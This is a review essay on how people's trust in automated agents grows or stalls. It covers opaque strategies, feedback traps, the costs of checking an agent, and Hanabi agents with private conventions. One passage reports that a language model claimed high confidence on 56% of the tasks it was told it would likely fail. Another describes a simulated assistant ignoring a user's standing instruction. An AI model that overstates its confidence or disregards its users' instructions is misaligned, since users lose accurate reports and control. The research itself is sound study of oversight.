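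### Flat curves that come from the person

Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by their average trust and how well the model predicted their trust, and found three types. *Bayesian decision makers* adjust their trust to the agent's record and then settle. The trust of *oscillators* swings sharply up and down. *Disbelievers* report very low trust whatever the agent does. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same types among 45 people who searched 100 houses in a simulated town on a drone's advice.

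The largest of these studies is *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). In it, 130 people steered a moving circle towards a target with a joystick while checking drone photographs for intruders. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" on each of 100 trials and was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group. Ninety-one people were Bayesian decision makers, 14 were oscillators and 25 were disbelievers. The proportions of the three types did not differ significantly between the reliability levels, although those levels were close together.

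The disbelievers' average trust was equivalent to about 12 on a 100-point scale, far below the detector's success rate. Everyone learned after every trial whether the detector had been right, so a lack of information doesn't explain this low trust. Disbelievers had expected less from the technology before they started. They also checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. The extra checking did not significantly improve their detection scores, and it left them less time for steering, so they earned fewer points overall.

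The fitted weights show how such a curve arises. The disbelievers' average success weight was 0.43 and their average failure weight was 6.48, so one failure counted about fifteen times as much as one success. At those weights, trust in a detector that is right two-thirds of the time would settle at about 12. The Bayesian decision makers were not quite free of negativity bias, even though their average success weight (2.21) was slightly higher than their average failure weight (1.88). Their starting totals put their trust at about 64, and from that level a failure moved trust roughly one and a half times as far as a success. A user with their average numbers would have gained only about two points over the 100 trials, because trust began close to what the detector deserved. Individuals varied around these group averages, but the two groups illustrate two kinds of flat curve, one far too low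 and the other about right.

Disbelievers also rated their understanding of the detector lower than Bayesian decision makers did, at 3.36 out of 5 compared with 3.83. This is the only result here that links trust to understanding. People may have distrusted the detector because they did not understand it, or they may not have tried to understand it because they already distrusted it. Chung and Yang asked about understanding only at the end, so we cannot tell from the ratings which came first.

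Differences between people can easily look like an effect of opacity. For example, one group of 20 might work with a readable agent and another with an opaque one, with disbelievers' trust staying at 12 and everyone else's reaching 80. If chance put two disbelievers in the first group and six in the second, the averages would be 73 and 60, even though opacity made no difference to anyone. Screening people beforehand would help only a little. Chung and Yang's model used seven personality traits and expectations to predict a person's type with 70% accuracy, but 70% of their participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would have been equally accurate. It is safer to have each person work with both agents, or to plot individual curves as well as averages.

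### Equal records, unequal trust

The models assume that trust follows what the agent does when people use it. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, describe a game in which trust did not follow the agent's behavior. In each of 120 rounds, a participant had 40 points to keep or divide among three partners. A program secretly ran all three. A partner that took part in the round received four times what the participant sent, and could return some of it. For the first 70 rounds, all three partners returned three points for every point sent and differed only in how often they took part. One took part in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. When a partner was absent, the participant got back the points sent to it.

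Participants sent more and more points to the partner that was always available and fewer and fewer to the other two, although no partner had failed them in a completed exchange. The Beta model cannot account for this decline, because in it trust falls only after a failure. Collins and Juvina explain it by discounting, in which trust fades a little each time the partner is unavailable. From round 71, the partners returned, on average, only as many points as the participant had sent. Participants then sent far fewer points to the partner they had favoured and briefly sent more to the other two. They did this within about three rounds, too soon for most to have seen how the least available partner now behaved. They were apparently judging one agent partly by what another had done, which could also happen when people work with a readable and an opaque agent in the same session.

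Points sent measure reliance, and participants had a good reason to favour the constant partner. A point sent to it earned three every round, while a point sent to the rarest partner earned about 1.3 on average because it usually came straight back. Someone who trusted all three equally but wanted the most points would have sent everything to the constant partner. Average trust in a questionnaire after the game was 3.58 for the constant partner, 2.90 for the intermediate one and 2.76 for the rarest. This suggests that attitudes differed too, although participants may have counted turning up as part of being trustworthy. Collins and Juvina also dropped 11 of their 44 participants for erratic play. Still, the game shows that reliance can grow for one agent and shrink for another even when both repay people equally well on every completed exchange.

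Trust did grow in a shorter coin entrustment game, described in *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (Wu, Paeng and colleagues, 2016). In each round, two players each start with ten coins and hand between one and ten of them to the other. Each player then keeps the coins received or returns them, and returned coins double. The 230 online participants all played against the same program, but the researchers told some that it was a robot and others that it was a human. The average number of coins entrusted to the "robot" rose from 5.0 in the first round to 7.2 just before the eighth, compared with 6.8 for the "human" at that point. In the eighth round, the program kept the coins in a planned betrayal. A laboratory version with 32 students showed a similar rise and a drop after the betrayal, but no significant difference between robot and human partners.

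Players' trust grew even though nobody told them how the robot made its decisions. But its rule was probably easy to guess, because it generally returned coins to players who returned theirs and entrusted more as cooperation continued. Players may have been following its lead when they entrusted more themselves. A robot that returned coins just as reliably, but varied its own offers for no visible reason, would have been a better test of opacity.

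## Why might an unreadable strategy hold trust back, and why might it do the opposite?

Suppose two agents have the same record, but users can read the strategy of only one. Trust in the other might grow more slowly because its actions offer little evidence of skill, its record is hard to apply to new cases, users who avoid it learn nothing about it, and users may doubt what it is trying to do. But some game theorists predict that people may stop checking an agent precisely because it is hard to check.

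### Weak evidence from behaviour

Someone who watches an agent search a field can judge its skill from how it moves and from what it finds. Suppose she starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to be skilled or to be moving at random. By Bayes' rule, each move she sees multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable that move is from a skilled agent than from a random one:

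odds after n moves = starting odds × Lⁿ

If L is 3, five moves turn even odds into 243 to 1, a probability of over 0.99 that the agent is skilled. If skilled and random agents move almost alike, L might be only 1.1. Five moves then give odds of 1.6 to 1, a probability of 0.62, and she would need 49 moves to pass 0.99. The calculation treats each move as independent evidence, so it overstates how much she learns when one odd plan produces a run of odd moves.

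Her belief still rises as long as L is above 1, so this argument supports the weak form of the claim, that opacity slows the growth of trust. Growth would stop only if L were exactly 1. L could also be below 1, because it depends on what she expects skill to look like. If she expects a good searcher to sweep the field row by row, she may count each jump by an excellent searcher against it. If L were 0.8, five moves would lower her probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

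A user who cannot work out an agent's strategy from its moves can still judge the agent by its results. Suppose she wants to know whether it is right 90% of the time or only 60%. Each success multiplies the odds that it is right 90% of the time by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and each failure multiplies them by 0.25 (0.1 divided by 0.4). If she starts with even odds, nine successes in ten tasks raise the probability to 0.91, and 18 in 20 raise it to 0.99.

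In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told laypeople how accurate a model had been in testing and then let them see how accurate it was in practice. Both figures affected trust, measured by ratings and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Because people respond to results, unreadable behaviour should matter most where results are rare, late or hard to judge. An ORION driver, for example, finds out at the end of the day how long the route took but can't compare that with how long her own route would have taken.

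### Knowing the success rate but not the safe cases

A user who knows only that an agent is right 80% of the time cannot tell which new cases it will get wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game around this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*. Online workers decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and overriding Marvin neither earned nor cost anything. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers drew the rule for defects at random, so workers could learn when Marvin failed but not how to spot defects themselves.

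Suppose Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, and 20 objects in 100 are small circles. A worker who knows only the 80% success rate and accepts all of Marvin's advice earns $3.20 when it is correct and loses $3.20 when it is wrong. If the worker has noticed the pattern, they override Marvin on small circles and keep the $3.20.

Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. They varied how simple and how consistent this boundary was. Workers earned more when the AI erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. Workers earned less when each object had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

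Inconsistent errors were even harder to learn. In some versions Marvin was always right outside the boundary but failed only 70% or 85% of the time inside it, and more workers chose correctly as the game went on. In another version Marvin also failed 15% of the time outside the boundary. Workers then learned very little, and correct choices stayed near 50%. This may partly be because they had less to gain from finding the pattern, since accepting advice outside the boundary earned an average of only 1 cent in that version instead of 4. Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

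Workers could learn when Marvin failed without learning its strategy, so an opaque agent with simple, consistent errors may still be easy to use well. Opacity hurts when users need to know the strategy to predict the errors. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in an AI that played a battle game. One fault made its troops stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the AI better chose better moments to use it, and some could lure enemies away from the places that triggered a fault. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex, more capable one.

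A user who cannot tell small circles from the rest will probably trust Marvin at the same middling level on every object, which is too much for the small circles and too little for everything else. Her average rating may match Marvin's success rate exactly, and further experience gives her no reason to change it. On a graph this would look like a justified plateau, but a user who understood the pattern of errors would trust Marvin almost completely on four objects in five.

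### The feedback trap

Both of these arguments assume that users see the results. Often they see them only if they use the agent. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can either do each task herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay a fee c to delegate it to an AI agent that may fail. A completed task is worth r. She does best to delegate when the agent's chance of success, p, satisfies:

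p > 1 − (e − c) / r

If a completed task is worth 10, her effort costs 4, and the fee is 1, the threshold is 0.7. Below it, she does the task herself and learns nothing about the agent.

The Beta model, which treats trust as the share of good experiences in a running count of good and bad ones, shows how easily an early failure can stop trust from growing. Suppose a user starts with a count of three good experiences and one bad, so her trust is 0.75. If the agent fails on the first task, her trust drops to 0.60. If it succeeds on the first and fails on the second, her trust drops to 0.67. In both cases she stops delegating, so her trust stays at that level indefinitely. An agent that is right 90% of the time would lose 19% of such users within two tasks, before they could see the record that would justify more trust.

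Users of readable agents fall into the trap too, but opacity could make it worse by lowering people's initial trust, so they tolerate less early failure. It also removes one reason to try the agent again. A driver who follows her own route can still look at the one ORION proposed, and she may give the software another try if she can see why it skips a house.

Laboratory experiments that show every participant every result remove the trap, so they may underestimate how much opacity holds trust back in ordinary use. Some workplaces remove it too. A driver whose supervisor insists on ORION will see its results whatever she thinks of it, and others may hear about it from colleagues.

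### Doubt about intention

A good record may also leave users unsure what an agent is trying to do. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, give the example of a virtual sales agent on a shopping site. A customer who likes what it recommends still doesn't know whether a cheaper product would have done as well, or whether the shop favours one manufacturer. An honest agent and a self-serving one might both recommend products that work, in which case L is close to 1 and more good purchases barely help her tell which kind of agent she is using. The strong form of the claim, that further good results no longer raise trust, seems most plausible in cases like this.

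*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* tested whether people judge a robot's capability separately from its intention. In the experiment, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose its own search location. The drone was either good or poor at flying in bad weather, and either cautious or willing to risk failure for more targets. Among the 200 people who knew they were working with a robot, rating its capability 10 points higher went with about 4 points more trust, while rating its appetite for risk 10 points higher went with about 2 points more. Risk-takers were more willing to delegate to a drone they saw as a risk-taker, and cautious people were less willing to do so.

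Participants' judgements of the drone's capability and its appetite for risk also carried over separately to new tasks. Capability ratings changed less when the drone moved to mapping, which needed the same flying skills, than when it moved to fighting fires. Ratings of its appetite for risk changed less when it moved to fighting fires, which posed a similar choice between risk and reward. But "intention" here meant appetite for risk, not honesty, and the drone was fairly readable. Between 53% and 70% of participants, depending on the drone, picked its type correctly from four options.

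In the model by Arghal and colleagues, users form separate beliefs about an agent's honesty and its ability, and one observation can push these beliefs in opposite directions. If dishonest agents always claim high confidence, an agent that admits low confidence must be honest. But its low confidence also suggests that it is weak, because weak agents find the task hard more often. A single trust rating could stay flat while both beliefs changed.

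Users can be right to doubt an agent's honesty. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of those tasks. A user who held back some trust from that agent would be better calibrated than one who took its reports at face value.

### Why people might check less

Han and colleagues argue that checking takes more effort with intelligent agents than with human partners, because the agents are less transparent and less able to explain themselves. If checking takes more effort, people have a reason to do less of it. The researchers define trust as this shortcut, which saves people from verifying every action. Lee and See would call skipping a check reliance, which may not match the person's attitude toward the agent.

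The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. Two players meet for an average of 50 rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. A sales agent might defect by pushing an overpriced product, and a customer might defect by refusing to use the agent. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other loses 1. A player gives up 0.25 points to find out what the partner really did.

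A player who uses *tit-for-tat* copies the partner's last move and so has to check every round. A *trust-based* player does the same until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. After that, the player cooperates and checks each round with a probability of one in four, returning to tit-for-tat if a check reveals a defection. An *exploiter* cooperates until the partner trusts it and then always defects. Over exactly 50 rounds, the payoffs work out as follows:

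| User's strategy | Points with a partner that always cooperates | Points with an exploiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every round (tit-for-tat) | 37.5 | −10.3 |
| Check three rounds, then one in four | 46.3 | −12.5 |
| Never check, always cooperate | 50 | −44 |

With a cooperative partner, the trust-based player makes about 15 checks instead of 50 and scores 8.8 points more. With an exploiter, it takes an average of four rounds to notice the defection instead of one, and scores 2.3 points fewer overall. If these were the only two kinds of partner, occasional checking would beat constant checking if fewer than about 80% of partners were exploiters, and would beat never checking if more than about 10% were.

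Opacity might lead to more trust because it makes checks more costly, and the saving from checking less often grows in proportion to that cost. When a check costs 0.50 instead of 0.25, the trust-based player saves 17.6 points with a cooperative partner. However, in Han and colleagues' simulations, trust-based players were the most common type only while a check cost up to about 0.3. Beyond that, players who always defect took over. Defecting here means refusing to use the agent, so the model predicts that users will check a moderately opaque agent less and won't use a very opaque one. Trust-based players also did better in longer interactions. They did worse if they checked too rarely once they trusted a partner, because exploiters then spread.

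*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds developers who can respond to users' habits. A developer can build a safe system at extra cost or an unsafe one at the risk of a fine. In one set of simulations, the fine was much smaller than the cost of safety. When checks were cheap, developers settled on safe systems. When checks were expensive, most users at first adopted the technology without checking. Developers then switched to unsafe systems, and adoption collapsed. A researcher who stopped measuring before the switch would see reliance rising and might mistake it for well-founded trust.

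These models show which strategies spread, so they can't tell us how a person's trust changes. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, acknowledge that they fixed both how much good behaviour a player needs to see and how often that player checks afterwards. A real user might respond to an opaque agent by demanding ten good rounds instead of three. The models also assume that a check always reveals the truth, but a customer may study a recommendation for an hour and still not know whose interests it served.

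Checking an agent less can protect trust in it, whether or not the agent deserves that trust. Perret and colleagues found that trust-based players often kept cooperating after a partner's accidental defection because they hadn't been checking. This reverses the feedback trap, since a user who rarely checks sees few of the errors that would lower her trust.

### Telling the two predictions apart

Both predictions could hold for the same agent, depending on whether the user watches it work. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) model a supervisor who watches a robot less often as trust grows. If she watches and sees an unexpected plan, she may stop the robot and trust it less. If she doesn't watch and later finds the job done, she may trust it more. The same strange but efficient plan can therefore lower trust in a new robot without harming trust in an established one.

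An experiment could separate the predictions by setting the effort a check takes independently of how readable the agent is. Suppose two agents have identical records and take equal effort to check. If opacity holds trust back, users should check the opaque agent more often. If opacity matters only because it makes checking harder, users should check both equally often, and should check the opaque agent less once checking it takes more effort.

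Users may check an agent less to save money, not because they trust it more. Perret and colleagues cite an investment game in which people checked their partners less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds. The effect of price could be thrift alone. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which AI agents paid a coin to verify a partner's answer. The agents checked a reliably correct partner far less than a partner with no record, and a single early failure largely prevented this drop. A check cost the same in each case, so thrift cannot explain the difference.

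Perret and colleagues propose a similar test in which people take advice from an AI system and can pay to verify it. Researchers could extend it by cutting the price of a check to the same small amount for everyone after, say, 40 tasks. Users who had come to trust the opaque agent would mostly keep skipping checks, while those put off by the price would start checking. Asking users to bet on the agent's next answer would give a second measure of trust that does not depend on the price of a check.

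The researchers could then lower the agent's accuracy from 90% to 60% without warning, to test whether users' trust still matches its reliability. Over the next ten tasks, a user who checks every answer would find about four errors, while one who checks a quarter of the answers would find about one and might well attribute it to chance.

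## Does a hard-to-read strategy lower trust, or slow its growth, apart from ability?

People tend to give higher trust ratings to agents whose behaviour they can understand. In one experiment, people supervised a robot whose routes made no sense to them, and their trust in it stayed flat over ten rounds. But no published experiment appears to have tracked trust over many trials while varying only how easy the agent was to understand and keeping its results equal. It is therefore unclear whether the robot's hard-to-read strategy kept trust from growing.

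### One readable searcher and two that look alike

In *Human Trust of Autonomous Agent Varies With Strategy and Capability* (2021), Dekarske and Joshi asked 14 people to search an on-screen grid for target objects alongside a series of automated searchers. The searchers differed in how they moved and in the share of targets they reported, and both differences had a statistically significant effect on trust. People felt most familiar with the most legible strategies and gave higher trust ratings to searchers that used them. The analysis treated each trial separately, so it cannot show whether trust in the legible searchers grew faster or was simply higher from the start.

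The larger experiment by Dekarske and colleagues put 80 people, most of them women of about 20, through 63 trials each. The grid held 49 circles, and between five and fifteen of them had an orange centre and counted as targets. A cover hid the grid except where participants moved a small spotlight with the arrow keys. They had 20 seconds, about 80% of the time they would have needed to pass over every circle. The automated searcher moved across the grid at the same time, leaving a trail, and used one of three strategies:

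- The *row-by-row* searcher swept back and forth in the same pattern every time.
- The *random* searcher received a push in a random direction at each moment.
- The *direct* searcher went straight from target to target, in random order.

A searcher's colour indicated its ability. Searchers of one colour reported 20% of the targets they had crossed, those of another reported 50%, and those of the third reported all of them. Nobody told participants this, but they could work it out because the screen showed the correct total at the end of each trial. They then rated their familiarity with the searcher's strategy, its reliability and their trust in it.

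The trials came in three blocks of 21. For 42 people, the strategy stayed the same throughout a block while ability changed from trial to trial. For the other 38, ability stayed the same while the strategy changed. Average trust rose with ability in both groups:

| Share of crossed targets reported | Trust, same strategy throughout a block | Trust, same ability throughout a block |
| --- | --- | --- |
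| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

On this scale, 0 is the lowest trust rating a person gave during the experiment and 1 is the highest. A score of 0.53 is about halfway between a person's own extremes, whether those were 1 and 9 or 5 and 6. Rescaling the ratings this way makes people easier to compare, but the scores can't show whether anyone trusted a searcher too much or too little.

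Ability accounted for only 18% of the variation in individual ratings in one group and 20% in the other. Earlier trials helped explain some of the rest. A time-series model that included them reduced the typical error from 0.097 to 0.067 in the first group and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the second. Those errors must refer to each group's average trust on each trial, because individual ratings were typically about 0.3 away from the regression's predictions. When the first group's time-series model was applied to the second group, its error was 0.067, slightly worse than the simple regression's 0.062. The model may have fitted the particular order of the trials as well as a general pattern in trust.

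### The missing strategy term

None of the 2024 models includes strategy. Dekarske and colleagues left it out because they found it collinear with ability, so a regression could not separate the two effects. This is surprising because their design combined every strategy with every level of ability.

The cause may be how Dekarske and colleagues coded the data. Their regression has a separate column for each of the three levels of ability, and each trial has a 1 in one of these columns and a 0 in the other two. If strategy also had three columns of this kind, adding 10 to every ability coefficient and subtracting 10 from every strategy coefficient would not change any prediction. Many sets of coefficients would then fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure could return absurdly large ones. They do report large coefficients when they included strategy. The usual remedy is to drop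 the column for one strategy and measure the other two strategies against that one.

The published figures still put a rough limit on the effect of strategy. In the second group, strategy changed from trial to trial, yet a model that predicted trust from ability alone had a typical error of 0.062. If strategy caused all of that error and the three strategies came up equally often, average trust would differ by about 0.15 between the most and least trusted strategies, compared with 0.35 between the most and least able searchers. So in that group, strategy mattered less than half as much as ability, at least for average trust on a given trial.

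Even a model with a strategy term would not isolate readability, because strategy also affected how many targets a searcher found. Suppose a grid has ten targets. The direct searcher might cross all ten, the row-by-row searcher eight before time ran out, and the random searcher four. They would then report these numbers, before rounding:

| Strategy | Reports 20% | Reports 50% | Reports 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
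| Direct | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Row by row | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Random | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

In this example, a random searcher that reports everything it finds gives a lower count than a direct searcher that reports half. A participant who trusted the random searcher less might be reacting to the count rather than to how it moved. The most informative comparison is between the row-by-row and direct searchers. If people trusted the row-by-row searcher more even though it found fewer targets, its poorer results could not explain the preference.

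The row-by-row searcher's readable path could still have made its results more useful. Participants tended to stay out of the area it was covering. Someone who searches only the rows it has not reached can add the two counts together, but with a searcher that wanders all over the grid, they risk counting some targets twice. Higher trust in the row-by-row searcher could therefore be a reasonable response to its usefulness as a partner.

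Neither grid-search paper tests whether trust grew at different rates under different strategies. The first group's data could be used for such a test, because participants saw each strategy for 21 trials in a row. But they all saw the three strategies in the same order, so a slower rise in the last block might only mean that they were tired or had already made up their minds. In the second group, each searcher switched between all three strategies within a block, so there is no separate trust curve for each strategy.

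### When people can predict the errors

A real-time aiming game gives better evidence on predictability, because the researchers tried to match the agents' ability. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from falling missiles. An automated agent aimed the gun, but only the person could fire it, and they could take over the aiming at any time. Two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles when playing alone in simulations, and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent tended to miss in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while the other's misses had no consistent direction. Everyone also played with a perfect agent and with no agent.

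| Agent | Trust (1–11) | Seconds of manual aiming per 90-second round | Workload score | Missiles destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, predictable misses | 7.82 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 82% |
| Good, unpredictable misses | 6.28 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 72% |
| Poor, predictable misses | 2.16 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 60% |
| Poor, unpredictable misses | 2.17 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 58% |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 98% |
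| None | – | 25.1 | – | 64% |

With the good agents, predictable misses raised trust by about 1.5 points, halved the time people spent aiming for themselves, and reduced workload. With the poor agents, predictability made no difference to trust. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge making these agents so inaccurate that participants found it hard to notice how they missed.

The game also allows a rough check on whether trust matched ability. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust was 68 in the good predictable agent, 53 in the good unpredictable one and 12 in both poor agents. If the right rating equals the percentage of missiles an agent hits alone, trust in the good predictable agent was almost exactly right, and trust in the other three was 17 or 18 points too low. In this game, predictability brought trust in the good agent closer to the right level without raising trust in the poor one. The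 result for the poor agent may not hold when people can recognise the agent's errors.

The agents were matched in ability only when they played alone. Participants destroyed 82% of the missiles with the good predictable agent and 72% with the good unpredictable one, presumably because they could learn to correct for a consistent miss. They may have trusted the predictable agent more because they did better with it. A fairer test of readability would also have to keep the joint results equal, perhaps by showing people recordings of the agent playing alone.

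This was also a test of predictable errors. Participants could see that every agent was trying to aim at the nearest threat or something close to it, and only the pattern of its misses varied. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) describes an experiment that varied a robot's legibility, predictability and explainability separately. Legibility and explainability each affected both trust in the robot's performance and moral trust in it, while predictability significantly affected only trust in performance. Making a robot's next move easier to foresee may therefore do little for someone who doubts its intentions. None of the three factors significantly changed the effect of the others. These results concern the level of trust, not its growth.

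Daronnat and colleagues asked for a trust rating after each of three rounds, but the rounds always went from easy to hard, so the harder task could have hidden any rise in trust with practice. By the last round, missiles arrived four times as often and fell twice as fast as in the first. Across all the agents, trust was almost unrelated to difficulty (correlation −0.08). They do not test whether trust changed differently for predictable and unpredictable agents, and four and a half minutes with each agent would be a short time for detecting a stall in trust anyway.

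### A flat curve over ten rounds

Zahedi and colleagues modelled a supervisor who watches a robot less often as trust grows, and tested the model on 79 people, nearly all students. In each of ten rounds, a robot carried out an errand on a grid map while participants chose either to watch it or to label images for extra points. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. Those watching could stop it and take 50 points. Everyone rated their trust after each round.

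The robot's map differed from the one participants saw. For 18 people, the robot always took the route that looked best on their map, and for another 17 it always took the route that was best on its own map. On three of the four maps, this second route looked impossible to the participants, and on the fourth it looked needlessly long.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that trust stalls. Trust in the robot that took the expected routes rose strongly between the first round and the tenth. Trust in the robot that took the unexpected routes did not change significantly and ended at an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was too low, because the robot would have reached its goal every time if left alone. Trust also stayed flat among 20 people whose robot switched at random between the two kinds of route.

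The flat curve has several possible causes besides opacity. The robot's visible record was probably worse when it took unexpected routes, because people who stopped it did not see it succeed. From the participants' choices, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that people in the lowest quarter of the trust scale watched the robot in 72% of rounds, compared with 23% for those in the highest quarter. The people who trusted the robot least were therefore the most likely to see it take a strange route and stop it. Those who labelled images instead of watching learned only whether the robot had reached its goal.

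Another cause may be the questionnaire. One of its four items asks to what extent people can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. Suppose two robots both score 6 out of 10 on each of the other three items, but one scores 9 for predictability and the other 1. Their overall trust scores would be 0.68 and 0.48.

Participants may also have understood the robot's route well enough and concluded that it was wrong. According to the instructions, the robot should take the shortest route, and it might sense or believe something different about the map, though this was not necessarily true. A robot that heads for what looks like a wall is easy to mistake for a faulty one. Someone watching a searcher wander across a hidden grid has less reason to think it has broken a rule.

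The statistical evidence is weaker than the two curves suggest, because the paper does not directly compare growth in trust between the expected and unexpected routes. It instead compares the unexpected routes with a fourth condition, in which the robot took expected routes until trust was high and then switched to efficient ones. Trust in this robot rose to 0.74. The difference in growth between these two conditions was not quite significant (p = 0.096), but it became significant (p = 0.043) when the researchers removed one possible outlier. The comparison included only 31 people, because the researchers had excluded anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer.

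The result also shows that trust can grow more in a less efficient robot. Trust grew when the robot took the routes participants expected, which were less efficient, and stayed flat when it took its own best routes. On one map, the expected route cost the robot 12 units and its best route 6, and on another the costs were 500 and 19, because of obstacles that participants could not see. These costs did not affect participants' points.

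### Trust can fall while results stay perfect

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* reports a study in which 30 people read logs of a simulated week with an assistant. Every outcome in the logs was correct, so a poor record cannot explain changes in trust. In one log, a user tells the assistant always to ask before adding a language-review session to the calendar. It asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, though the session is sensible and conflicts with nothing.

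Trust dropped by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, but rose by only 1.27 points when the change went the other way. In logs where the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 by the end of the week, even though participants rated the appropriateness of its last action at 4.71 out of 5.

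This shows that the way an agent acts can lower trust and keep it low even if its results never suffer. But participants could see exactly what the assistant had done and why they disliked it, so the drop in trust can't be attributed to opacity. The drop was also arguably justified, because an assistant that ignores one instruction may later ignore a more important one. An agent that follows every instruction doesn't give people this reason to distrust it, even if its strategy is hard to read.

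### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether people can read an agent's strategy while holding the agent's performance constant and tracking trust over many trials. No published study appears to have found that trust stayed flat *because* users could not infer a strategy, so that explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis.

Some studies report trust or cooperation that failed to grow for reasons other than a hard-to-read strategy. Scientific American describes a game in which people played 50 rounds with a bot whose strategy was good for both players. When the bot identified itself as a bot, people cooperated with it less than with other humans. Talal Rahwan, a senior author of the study, said that people "just stuck to their prejudice" whatever the algorithm did. Because the label alone reduced cooperation, a test of opacity should compare two machines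 rather than a machine and a person.

Trust can also decline without any change in how readable an agent is. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied teams operating a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, in which a person secretly played the automated teammate. Trust in this teammate was lowest in the worst-performing teams, but it fell over time at every level of team performance. Researchers who tested only an opaque agent could easily blame a similar decline on its strategy.

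Programmers wrote the searchers, aiming agents and robot routes by hand, whereas the partners in card-game experiments learned their own conventions. The grid-search task could still test the question directly with fairly small changes. Researchers could make the row-by-row and direct searchers report the same number of targets on each trial, and have participants watch without searching themselves. Half the participants would see only the row-by-row searcher and the other half only the direct one. With 63 trials each, participants would give enough ratings to compare how fast trust grows.

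## Do people come to trust learned partners whose conventions they cannot read?

Nobody writes the strategy of an agent that learns by trial and error, and the agent may settle on habits that make little sense to anyone else. Researchers have studied how people get on with such partners mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In a 2021 experiment, players trusted a leading learned agent less than a rule-based one, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly. In a 2025 experiment, a larger group rated some learned agents above rule-based ones. Researchers have not reported how trust in a learned Hanabi partner changed from one game to the next.

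### Private conventions

In two-player Hanabi, the players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's hand but not her own. On each turn she plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. Each hint uses up a token, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses a life, and the game ends when it has lost three. The highest possible score is 25.

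Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so experienced players read more into them than their literal content. Suppose the red stack stands at 1 and a player learns that exactly one of her cards is red. If she can see no other red cards, hers could be any of the nine that remain. Only two of those are 2s, so the literal hint gives her a two in nine chance of playing the card successfully. But many players would take the hint as an instruction to play, and with a partner who shares that convention they would nearly always be right.

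*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much people gain from such unspoken meaning. In 425 games on a public website, people's plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the visible cards and the literal content of the hints would predict. The website's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players probably gain less.

An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop conventions too. Training rewards it only for the score, so any convention works as long as both copies use it, and separate training runs can settle on different ones. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), pairs of agents from separate runs scored barely above zero. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists published scores for a later agent, SAD, which averaged 24.0 with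 a copy of itself but 3.0 with partners it had not trained with. The paper calls these "secretive conventions".

Other-Play, a training method designed to avoid these codes, raised the average score with unfamiliar AI partners to 22.5, but the average with people was only 15.8. Some Other-Play agents still used a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. A person would probably play the card the hint pointed to, and might lose a life. If the person named a colour to get a card played, the agent might discard its own fifth card instead, as if it had ignored the hint. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) warns that rigid conventions can be a safety risk when people cannot adapt to them.

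### Similar scores, less trust

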